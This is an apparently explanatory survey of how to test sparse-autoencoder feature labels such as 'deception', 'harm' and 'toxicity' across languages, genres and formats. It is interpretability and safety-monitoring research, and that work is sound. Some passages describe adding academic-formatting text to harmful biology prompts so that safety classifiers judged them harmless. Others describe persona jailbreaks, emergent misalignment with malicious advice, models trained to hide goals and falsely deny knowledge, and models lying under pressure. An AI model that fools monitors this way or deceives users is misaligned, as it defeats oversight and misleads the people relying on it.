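|---|---|---|---|
| English, deceptive, with "lied" | Active | Active | Active |
| Chinese, deceptive, with 谎 | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Chinese, deceptive, without 谎 or similar words | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Chinese, honest, without such words | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the third row separates the last two features, and a plain translation of an English text with "lied" never produces it.

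The tester also needs new examples in each language of the word used without the concept, because "lie down" is useless once translated. Spanish has *parece mentira*, literally "it seems a lie", which people say when something is hard to believe, for example, that it is already Friday.

A feature can also pass because it responds to something that translation leaves in place, such as punctuation, numbers or names. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked at the features that six languages shared most consistently just before a model gave its answer. Of the nine features it describes, six were active on periods and colons, one on the word that introduces the answer (such as "is" or German *ist*), and two on the starts of steps or changes of format. All nine are good features, but an explainer given only their top texts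 might well have labeled some of them "reasoning".

### How often single features fail in translation

Karne's study is the most direct test of whether the labels of single features hold in other languages. It uses Gemma 3 27B, SAEs with 16,384 features per layer, and 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Serbian is a useful test case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one script to the other without changing a word.

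Karne selected features that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose Neuronpedia label describes content. Such features should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often they were inactive on those versions.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
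|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the same features were inactive 77% to 96% of the time. Most of them therefore respond to the same meaning in Serbian, but less reliably than the English results suggest. In layer 53, a feature that missed 7% of English paraphrases on average missed 35% of the same content in Serbian Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions differ only in script, so meaning or translation errors can't explain the gap between them. Karne suggests the model has seen much less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

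Features had to be active in Russian to be included, so the sample excluded most features for a single English word. These figures therefore describe only features that had already passed one translation test, and can't be used to estimate how many labeled features would fail it. None of the reported examples concerns deception, which the paper mentions only as a hypothetical case. Reading only the last token also misses features that are active at the word "lied" but inactive by the end of the sentence.

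Some of the misses were not translation failures. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fit the feature's top examples at least partly, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian version. The label was already doubtful in English.

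### What a failure can mean

When a feature is active on deceptive English texts but not on their translations, a trigger word is only one of several explanations, and each can be checked in a different way.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The feature depends on an English word | See whether it also fails on English paraphrases without the word |
| The translation lost the deception | Have native speakers read it |
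| The model doesn't understand the text | Ask it questions about the story in that language |
| The model handles the script poorly | Write the same text in another script, if the language has one |
| Another feature covers that language | Look for features active on the deceptive translations but not on the honest ones |
| The dictionary lacks a suitable feature | Train a dense probe on texts in that language |

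The first check is the most useful because it needs no translation. If a feature is active on English paraphrases that omit "lied" and its cognates but inactive in Hindi, an English trigger word is unlikely to be the cause.

Poor knowledge of a language can affect far more than one feature. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used the models' whole activity instead of SAE features. For each language $\ell$ they took $r_\ell$, the difference between the average activity on harmful prompts and on safe ones. They then computed how much of the English difference reappeared:

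$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A retention of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language shift the activity as far along the English direction as English prompts do. In layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, literal translations retained less than 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and six of the values were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers had corrected the translations, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the low values.

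An English "harm" feature that is inactive in Hausa doesn't necessarily depend on a trigger word, because the model's activity as a whole hardly moves in the direction that marks harm in English. The study doesn't include a widely used language such as French for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this effect is specific to languages with little training text. The models might also represent harm in these languages along other directions.

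Some features are specific to one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B for ones that belong to only one of 15 languages. They found 540, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early and middle layers. The study examines individual features, but it tests which language they belong to, not whether a moral label is right.

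The 540 also can't include a feature for "deception in German". To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens in a language and in at least 98% of its texts, which fits grammar and common words but no specific topic. The number of concepts with separate features for each language is therefore still unknown. Labels can also miss that a feature is specific to one language. Two features in layer 15 are specific to English, but their labels describe only conversational fragments and formal writing.

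The script can matter even when the language stays the same. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared languages written in their native script with the same languages written in Latin letters. In Gemma-2-2B, the two forms shared few language-associated features, and the Latin-letter versions shared almost none with English. Some of these languages rarely appear in Latin letters in training data, so unfamiliarity may be part of the cause.

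The SAE's training text is another possible cause. Andrylie and colleagues note that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, were trained mainly on English text. Such an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a pattern that appears only in Hindi, even if the model represents it.

For labels about moral judgment, the model's behavior may differ between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models drew on different moral values depending on the language. Reasoning about consequences was most common overall, but in Hindi the models relied more on duties and rules. A "moral judgment" feature that behaves differently in Hindi could reflect a real difference in how the model reasons.

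### What overlap between sets of features measures

Most multilingual studies compare whole sets of features and don't test single labels. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a researcher picks the five features that best predict harm in German and the five that best predict it in Hindi. If the lists share one feature, they contain nine different features between them, and the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. Two shared features give 2/8 = 0.25, three give 3/7 = 0.43, and four give 4/6 = 0.67. An overlap of 0.43 therefore means that the lists agree on most of their features, three out of five.

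The overlap also has to be compared with that of unrelated sentences. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), the features active on the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58. Unrelated sentences in the two scripts still had an overlap of 0.28, presumably because some features are active at the end of almost any sentence. In the larger study, with 300 sentences, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. For two sets of 22 features, a typical size in layer 31, those overlaps correspond to about 12 and 5 shared features. These comparisons are evidence that many features stay active when a sentence is translated, but they can't show whether a particular "deception" feature is one of them.

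Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, applied the measure to safety features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They translated potentially harmful English questions into seven other languages and had human annotators check a sample of 100 questions per language. For every language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer from the model and the five that best predicted a harmless one. In the early layers, the overlap between two languages was at most 0.096, which is less than one shared feature out of five on average. It rose in the middle layers, reaching 0.43 between German and Chinese for harmless-answer features in Gemma. In Qwen's late layers, the harmful-answer features for Arabic and Russian overlapped by 0.52.

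The low overlap in early layers is weak evidence that the languages represent harm separately. Upadhyaya and Sikdar report that early features carried almost no information about whether the answer would be harmful. The top five were therefore poor predictors too, and two such lists would differ even within one language.

Comparisons between languages lack a within-language baseline. Ma and colleagues' two lists of "reasoning" features both came from English texts, yet their overlap was only 0.06. To show that language causes a difference, a study would have to select features twice in each language and find less overlap between languages than within them.

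English had the least in common with the other languages in the late layers. Its overlap with any of them was at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. This matters because researchers often use English prompts to look for safety features.

An intervention gives better evidence that some of these features mix harm with language. In layer 19 of Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the features for harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Harmful answers to Vietnamese questions fell from 19.6% to 15.6%, but the share of output lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points. When they instead chose features whose directions were unrelated to the language, the output stayed in Vietnamese and harmful answers fell to 17.2%. A label such as "harm" would describe only part of what the features in the first test do.

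### Toxicity features across languages

Toxicity is the best-studied label that comes close to a moral one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, used 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. For each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, the team selected up to ten features that were active on many more toxic texts than harmless ones. The team then classified a new text as toxic if any selected feature was active anywhere in it.

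In English, this simple rule achieved an F1 score above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule flags. Flagging every text would score 0.67 here, since half of the texts are toxic. The top ten features for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers and among European languages. Features selected in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. The larger model did better than the smaller one.

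The good transfer to Russian rules out the idea that all the selected features respond only to English swear words. It leaves open whether they respond to swear words in many languages. Because one active feature is enough to flag a text, the result also doesn't show which of them transferred. A test of a single feature would need Russian insults without swear words and harmless Russian texts with them. (The next section discusses a classifier that Anthropic tested on translated and encoded prompts.)

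In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on all the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B at once, using toxicity data in five languages, and reported figures for each language. They also compared the 20 most important features for English with the top 20 for each of the other languages. The last column below converts the overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

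| Test language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on that language | Overlap with English | Shared features out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 | 7 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 | 2 |

The classifier trained on English did only a little better in Chinese than chance, which is about 0.5 on balanced data. The German result is harder to explain, because the classifier did much worse on German than on Russian, even though German is closer to English and uses the same alphabet. This doesn't fit the pattern in *Qwen-Scope*, where transfer mostly declined with distance from English.

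The drop may come from differences between the collections of text. The German texts may contain other kinds of insults, or their annotators may have had a different standard for toxicity. Gallifant and colleagues also ran a version with the inputs translated into English, and the scores barely changed, from 0.710 to 0.708 for German and from 0.592 to 0.593 for Chinese. If the foreign language had caused most of the drop, translation should have removed much of it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the paper is not entirely clear about which texts the classifiers in this version were trained on.

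A translation test of a "deception" feature uses the same stories in every language. If it used separate collections, such as English court reports and German novels, the feature could fail because of the type of text rather than the language.

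## Separating a concept from a genre, a format or a body of text

Lies are more common in novels and court reports than in recipes. A "deception" feature can therefore pass the insertion, paraphrase and translation tests and still respond only to a kind of writing, because a scene from a spy novel keeps its genre when it is paraphrased or translated into German. To rule this out, a tester has to keep the deception while changing the genre, such as news or fiction, and the format, such as a question or a list. The tester also has to know which body of text the explainer read, because a label that is accurate for that text can be wrong for another.

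### A format that counted as harmless

A format misled a safety classifier in a preliminary experiment at Anthropic. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) describes an attempt to separate harmful biology prompts, related to bioweapons, from harmless ones. The researchers trained one classifier on SAE features and compared it with a dense probe trained at the same layer. Both were trained on synthetic prompts.

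The feature classifier gave each feature a weight, so the researchers could see which ones it relied on. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts. Most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier learned a spurious correlation.

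Bricken and colleagues then exploited the quirk by writing three short pieces of text that strongly activated the feature and adding each to 300 harmful prompts, which made 900 altered prompts. Both classifiers had rated the original prompts as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all the altered ones as harmless, although the requests themselves had not changed.

The dense probe made the same mistake, so the SAE was not the cause. The feature did track academic formatting, and the mistake was to treat that formatting as evidence of good intentions. The SAE made this mistake easier to find. When the researchers instead looked for weaknesses through the dense probe's largest weights, they found polite thanks, but adding these to prompts left most of them classified as harmful.

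Contrastive selection on the same prompts would also pick this feature, and someone who looked only at the contrast could easily name it "benign intent". Testing on more data from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic test sets, where the same quirk had made the feature predictive, but stayed the same on prompts written by people.

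The feature classifier did better when the prompts changed form. Bricken and colleagues translated one test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and also encoded some of it in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a random harmful prompt $x^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a random harmless one $x^-$:

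$$\text{AUC} = P\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr)$$

The feature classifier scored 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. This gap was larger than on the untranslated prompts.

The dense probe in that comparison may have been a weak baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that it took each number in the vector at its highest value across all tokens, which makes little sense when single numbers seldom mean anything. On 60 datasets of their own, classifiers built on features pooled this way won 19.6% of the time against dense probes that read only the last token, and only 8.7% of the time against dense probes that learn which tokens to weigh. The researchers did not have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check the original result.

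### Finding shortcuts in the test texts

Quirks like this are common in datasets that take their two classes from different sources. Kantamneni and colleagues found several among their 113 classification tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another in March 2025, while preparing data on harmful requests. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), Llorente-Saguer removed one before training any probes.

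| Intended contrast | What else differed | AUC from that difference |
|---|---|---|
| Text by ChatGPT or by people | AI text more often ended in a period | 0.82, from a punctuation feature |
| Headlines from the Obama years or from other years | A feature for strings of numbers was more active on one class | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) or ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | Every harmful request ended in a period | Above 0.99 |
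| Harmful requests (HarmBench) or ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | Only the ordinary set contained questions | Not reported |

In the raw AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, whether a prompt ended in a period was enough to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Anyone who selects "harm" features on these prompts therefore risks selecting punctuation features, and a high AUC on held-out prompts from the same two sources would seem to confirm the choice.

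Features are a convenient way to find such shortcuts, because a label like "question marks" at the top of a list of "harm" features is an obvious warning. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the missing questions with dense probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found the period in the ChatGPT data with a simpler method. They ran an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and saw that it was most active on punctuation.

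A disagreement between a feature and a dataset can also mean that the dataset is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but was also active on sentences that a well-known collection marked as grammatical. Many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the collection's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. A tester should therefore read some of a moral feature's apparent false positives before counting them as errors.

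### How the labeling text shapes the label

Even without a shortcut, the explainer can only describe the text it is given. Public labels come mostly from general web text, and a feature may look different in hospital records. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (November 2025), Ahsan and Wallace ran Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients leave. Several features did not fit their Neuronpedia labels.

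| Subject of the Neuronpedia label | Subject of the label from discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Maintaining and repairing vehicles | Medical procedures, especially replacing valves and other devices |
| Building and improving highways | Access to blood vessels, dialysis and blood flow |
| Goods and services that have to be kept in stock | Administrative work for patients, such as scheduling and discharge |

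The "vehicle maintenance" feature was active on text about replacing heart valves. Its top passages on Neuronpedia were also about replacing things, such as drives. The "highway" feature was active on words such as "bypass", which can mean a road around a town or a surgical route around a blocked artery.

To get the new labels, Ahsan and Wallace gave Llama 3.1 70B the ten discharge passages with the highest activations and ten on which the feature was inactive. They scored each label on further passages, taking 15 from each third of the feature's activation range and an equal number of inactive ones. Without passages from the lower thirds, a label that fits only the strongest activations would look more accurate than it is.

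The new labels fit hospital text better, but they aren't necessarily closer to what the features respond to. "Replacing a part" covers both valves and drives, while the old and new labels each describe only one setting. The highway feature may simply respond to the word "bypass", which neither of its labels mentions. A sentence about bypassing a queue would be a good test, since it involves neither roads nor blood. Comparing labels from two unrelated bodies of text can thus reveal a trigger that neither label mentions.

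Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case outside medicine. GPT-4o described one feature as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989. The description may have come from passages where Italian surnames appeared in lists of authors.

Ahsan and Wallace mainly studied race. They trained a classifier to predict from a summary's features whether the patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. The most predictive feature in both models had a label about African-American ethnicity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Its strongest activations included "Black", "African American" and pregnancy complications that are more common among Black patients. But it was also active on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and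 cocaine use.

The feature's activation at "cocaine" more likely reflects a stigmatizing association that the model learned than a mention of race, as someone relying on the public label would assume. Steering supports this interpretation. The researchers asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Amplifying the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, while amplifying a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. Race did not appear as a reason in any of the models' written explanations.

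Switching the feature off had mixed results. It reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46% when the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse. On more realistic tasks with real patient notes, switching off seven to nine race-related features hardly changed the answers. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models may mix race with medical concepts in these tasks, in which case no single label would cover it.

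The published passages are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, so they don't show how often it is active on cocaine use, or whether it responds to the word "cocaine" or to other hints about the patient in the same note. One could test the latter by putting the same sentence about cocaine into notes that differ only in the patient's stated race.

### Villains, sarcasm and the "toxic persona"

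Fiction is the hardest genre to separate from a moral concept, because so much of the wickedness in text comes from invented characters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI encountered this problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies why GPT-4o gives malicious answers in other fields after training on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. One such model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

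They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, amplified each in the original model, and kept the ten that best produced malicious answers. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine have descriptions that name a genre. Four mention fiction or fictional narratives, one first-person narrative, and one harsh reviews.

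Wang and colleagues note that many of these features are active over long stretches of a document, on tokens with no obvious connection to the concept. Inserting single words would probably not activate such features. That would not show that they represent a concept, because a feature for a genre could also be active throughout a document.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" gives three web passages for its "toxic persona" feature, each from a different genre: a transcript of two German prisoners of war joking about their air attacks, a mock-patriotic essay about Texas, and a news report on an award for sexist remarks. So the feature isn't tied to novels. But it does seem to respond to callous speech whether or not the writer approves of it, since the award exists to shame the speakers, so an alarm based on this feature might flag journalism.

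Wang and colleagues argue that the feature represents a type of character rather than a single trait. In chat data, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, including one that asks the model to play a career counselor without morals. They tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, using another model to judge which prompts described a transgressive persona for the assistant. The feature's highest activation separated the persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

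The 0.93 is more informative because both groups are attempts to get around the model's safety training. But persona jailbreaks also share a format, with a long description of a character and orders to stay in role. Some of the 0.93 could come from role-play itself, because the comparison doesn't include prompts in the same format with a decent character, such as a patient librarian.

Role-play can't explain everything, though. When Wang and colleagues amplified the feature, the model answered specifically like a comically evil character. On the same 44 test questions, the rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated the models that had become malicious from those that had not. The label "the voice of a callous or villainous character" would fit this evidence better than "fiction" or "malice".

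Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the texts behind similar features in four open models. They ran a million web documents, spread equally over 24 topics, through the models and took the 1,000 documents with the highest average activation for each feature. For a feature in Gemma 3 27B that they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", the top documents were largely about fictional villains. Across the features, most top documents were blogs, opinion posts and descriptions of characters on fan sites.

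An easy check is to look at how a feature's documents are spread over topics, which differed between features. Documents for the villain and domination features came from a few topics. For some sarcasm features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the documents, compared with about 4% each if the spread were even. Those features follow a tone of voice across subjects. Vetter and colleagues conclude that features involved in misalignment may reflect patterns of style rather than directly harmful content.

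Such features can still be useful. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model by reading descriptions, and 20% of them made a well-behaved model give malicious answers when amplified. Random features from the same pool almost never did. In Gemma 2, the average rate of malicious answers was 4.6% for the chosen features and 0.06% for the random ones. The descriptions therefore helped predict how the features affect a model's output, but they are a poorer guide to what activates the features. For example, a monitor that relies on a villain feature could flag a novelist whenever they ask for help with a thriller.

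### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompt styles

Smith and colleagues tested whether features could recognize one moral concept, harmful intent, across styles. A request has harmful intent if the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. They expected a few well-chosen features to transfer to new styles better than a dense probe, which has more freedom to pick up quirks of the training data.

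The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The training data combined HarmBench requests with Alpaca instructions, after removing formatting differences such as one set having no questions. They wrapped some harmful requests in four styles of jailbreak, including role-play and a string of odd characters. They also turned harmful text into harmless prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A feature for alarming vocabulary would also activate on these harmless prompts.

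The final test used prompts from other sources, two jailbreak styles absent from training, and two new kinds of harmless rewrite, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the unfamiliar styles.

| Probe | Familiar styles | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
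| Best single feature | Failed to fit even the training prompts | Much worse than the dense probe |

They had expected the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap, and the best single feature then came close to the dense probe in some cases. Dense probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ than on the original vector $x$, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and failures on other tasks.

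Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment shows about SAEs. He thought even a perfect SAE might not help sparse probes generalize better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is about classification, not SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use.

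A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a concept the model uses, or the SAE is bad at finding it. Another commenter suggested a third possibility, that the SAE finds the model's own version of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the one in the datasets.

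Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's fairer test. In three tasks where the style or language of the text changed, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. Dropping the lowest-ranked features raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. The gains were small compared with the losses caused by the change in style or language. In one task, the most relevant feature, for "living room", was inactive on the French phrase, which could not have been discovered by reading the English labels.

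Marks is probably right that the DeepMind result can't settle how good SAEs are in general. The dispute matters less for judging a label, because no single feature in those dictionaries matched harmful intent, as the datasets define it, across prompt styles. Whatever the reason, any of those features labeled "harmful requests" must miss many such requests or be active on many harmless ones.

The model itself does contain information about harmful intent. Llorente-Saguer looked for it in 12 small models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A single direction, fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, had an average AUC of 0.982. It transferred to two other collections of harmful requests, and it still worked when the harmless prompts were the dangerous-sounding ones from XSTest. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 80% of harmful ones.

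However, the direction depended on how Llorente-Saguer read the model's activity. Taking the highest value over all tokens gave one direction, and reading only the last token gave another, about 73° away in the same layer (a cosine similarity of about 0.29). Both directions worked well, so a low similarity between a "harm" feature and a probe is weak evidence against the feature's label, especially if the probe uses different tokens. He tested only single English prompts in clean formatting, without jailbreaks or unusual styles.

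### Crossing the concept with the genre

To separate a concept from a genre, a tester needs texts with and without the concept in every genre, which extends the two-by-two test for trigger words. The wording should stay as constant as possible. For deception, four versions of a two-sentence story can use the same few words:

| Version | Text | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She had watched the brakes fail the test. She told the board that they had passed. | Yes |
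| 2 | She had watched the brakes pass the test. She told the board that they had passed. | No |
| 3 | She had watched the brakes pass the test. She told the board that they had failed. | Yes |
| 4 | She had watched the brakes fail the test. She told the board that they had failed. | No |

No single word distinguishes the lies from the honest reports, because each word appears equally often in both. The second sentence is identical in versions 1 and 2, and again in versions 3 and 4. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the feature's activations at the end of the second sentence, the effect of the lie is

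$$\text{lie effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_1 - a_2) + (a_3 - a_4)\bigr]$$

The separate effects of "fail" and "passed" cancel out. A feature for contradictions would still pass this test, so the tester should add a version in which the speaker repeats a false result that she believes. A feature for deception should be inactive on that version.

The next step is to move the story into other genres. Version 1 might become:

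| Genre | Text |
|---|---|
| News | Ms. Ortiz had watched the brakes fail the test, emails show. She told the board that they had passed. |
| Fiction | Rain drummed on the shed roof. She had watched the brakes fail the test. She told the board that they had passed. |
| Forum | so i watched the brakes fail the test lol. told the board that they had passed |
| Clinical note | Pt saw that her drug screen was positive. Told employer that it was negative. |
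| Code | `if brake_test.failed: report_to_board("passed")` |

The clinical note needs a different subject, and the code has to show the lie as an instruction, so each needs its own honest version. About sixty stories on different subjects would make a reasonable set, as in the paraphrase test.

The results belong in a table by genre, because an average can hide a failure. Here are invented results for two features labeled "deception", as the percentage of texts on which each is active:

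| Genre | Feature A, lies | Feature A, honest | Feature B, lies | Feature B, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 88 | 81 | 90 | 4 |
| Forum | 35 | 22 | 84 | 5 |
| News | 20 | 12 | 80 | 3 |
| Clinical note | 5 | 3 | 41 | 2 |
| Code | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

Feature A mostly detects fiction. On average, it activates on lies only 6 percentage points more often than on honest texts. But comparing lies from novels with honest news reports would make its label look right, because it activates on 88% of the former and 12% of the latter. Feature B tracks deception, with an average difference of 58 points, but it would miss seven out of eight lies in code. Its label is therefore acceptable for novels and news but useless for monitoring a programming assistant.

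A dense probe can help explain why a feature fails in one genre, as it can for failed paraphrases. The tester trains the probe on the other genres and applies it to the one where the feature failed.

The last step is to relabel the feature on the kind of text where it will be used, following Ahsan and Wallace's procedure. For a programming assistant, that means code, error logs and the assistant's own messages. The tester compares the new label with the public one. If they differ, as with valves and vehicles, the tester can look for a description that covers both and try it on a third kind of text. If "replacing a part" is the right description, for example, the feature should also activate on a recipe blog's advice about changing a worn blender seal. If no common description passes this test, the label should name its setting, as in "valve replacement, in discharge summaries".

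## Testing deception labels on models that are lying

Tests that insert words, paraphrase, translate or change the genre all use text about deception. A "deception" feature that passes them may still be inactive while the model itself deceives a user, because lies differ from text about lying. A story about a lie usually includes both the truth and the false statement, and often a word such as "lied", while the lie itself contains only the false statement, in the words an honest speaker would use.

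Suppose a shop's AI assistant writes, "Your refund went out on Tuesday," although the shop's records show that the refund failed. A feature for the word "lie", like those in GPT-2 Small, would not activate on this message because the word doesn't appear. A feature that activates on deception in stories may also be inactive, because no narrator explains what really happened. Anthropic's researchers warned in 2024 that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

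### What a fair test needs

A false answer is not a lie if the model believes it, so the tester needs evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a "knowing falsehood" as an answer that asserts some statement $s$ although

$$\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

which means that model $M$ believes $s$ to be false in the context $C$, everything that comes before the answer. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

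- **The context:** The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a record that the refund failed.
- **Neutral questioning:** The model nearly always gives the other answer once the tester removes the pressure to lie and changes nothing else.
- **Training:** The model must have learned the fact to do well on its training text, as with common knowledge or a goal that researchers trained into it.

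This definition leaves out misleading statements that are true, so a feature for deception in a wider sense needs further tests.

A model trained to say something false is not necessarily lying when it says it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of public models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed what they denied.

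Cooney and colleagues checked whether the hidden belief in their own models affected other tasks. They trained one model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but replied that it had no information when asked directly about the user's gender. On new tasks of this kind, their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time.

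The honest answers also have to resemble the lies. Cooney and colleagues asked the same models whether they knew the user's age or hair color, which they didn't, so both honest and dishonest answers were denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though one of them did have it. A small neural network using activity from six layers distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 0.995. The two models' training also differed, which could affect their activity in ways unrelated to lying. That explanation is less likely because the network had learned from other lies, not from examples of these two models. The result concerns the models' whole activity and doesn't show that any single SAE feature carries the information.

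The instructions should not contain "lie", "deceive" or similar words, because a feature that responds to "deceive" could still be active when the answer begins. The safest approach is to give the model a reason to lie without mentioning lying.

The tester has to choose features on one set of lies and test them on another. If a dictionary has 65,536 features and none is related to lying, about 66 will still differ between lies and honest answers at $p < 0.001$ by chance. The second set should also contain different kinds of lies, because misleading differences can have causes other than chance.

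An invented example combines these requirements. A model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" ten times out of ten. Then a user writes, "My boss has already printed Sydney on 5,000 quiz cards and is very proud of them. What is the capital?" The model sometimes answers "Sydney" to this message.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, with the quiz cards | Sydney | Lie |
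| Capital, with the quiz cards | Canberra | Honest |
| Largest city, with the quiz cards | Sydney | Honest |
| Capital, from a model that believes it is Sydney | Sydney | Honest mistake |

The first two rows have the same prompt, so any difference between them can't be due to the quiz cards. The first and third have the same answer, so a difference there can't be due to the word "Sydney". The last row separates lying from being wrong, but it requires a second model with its own dictionary. A simpler version uses questions that the same model gets wrong without pressure. The tester should record activations only on the answer, since the prompt is not the model's statement.

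Repeated sampling can produce both honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, sampled each question up to 16 times, and kept the questions that a model answered both honestly and dishonestly. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

### Lies that models tell under pressure

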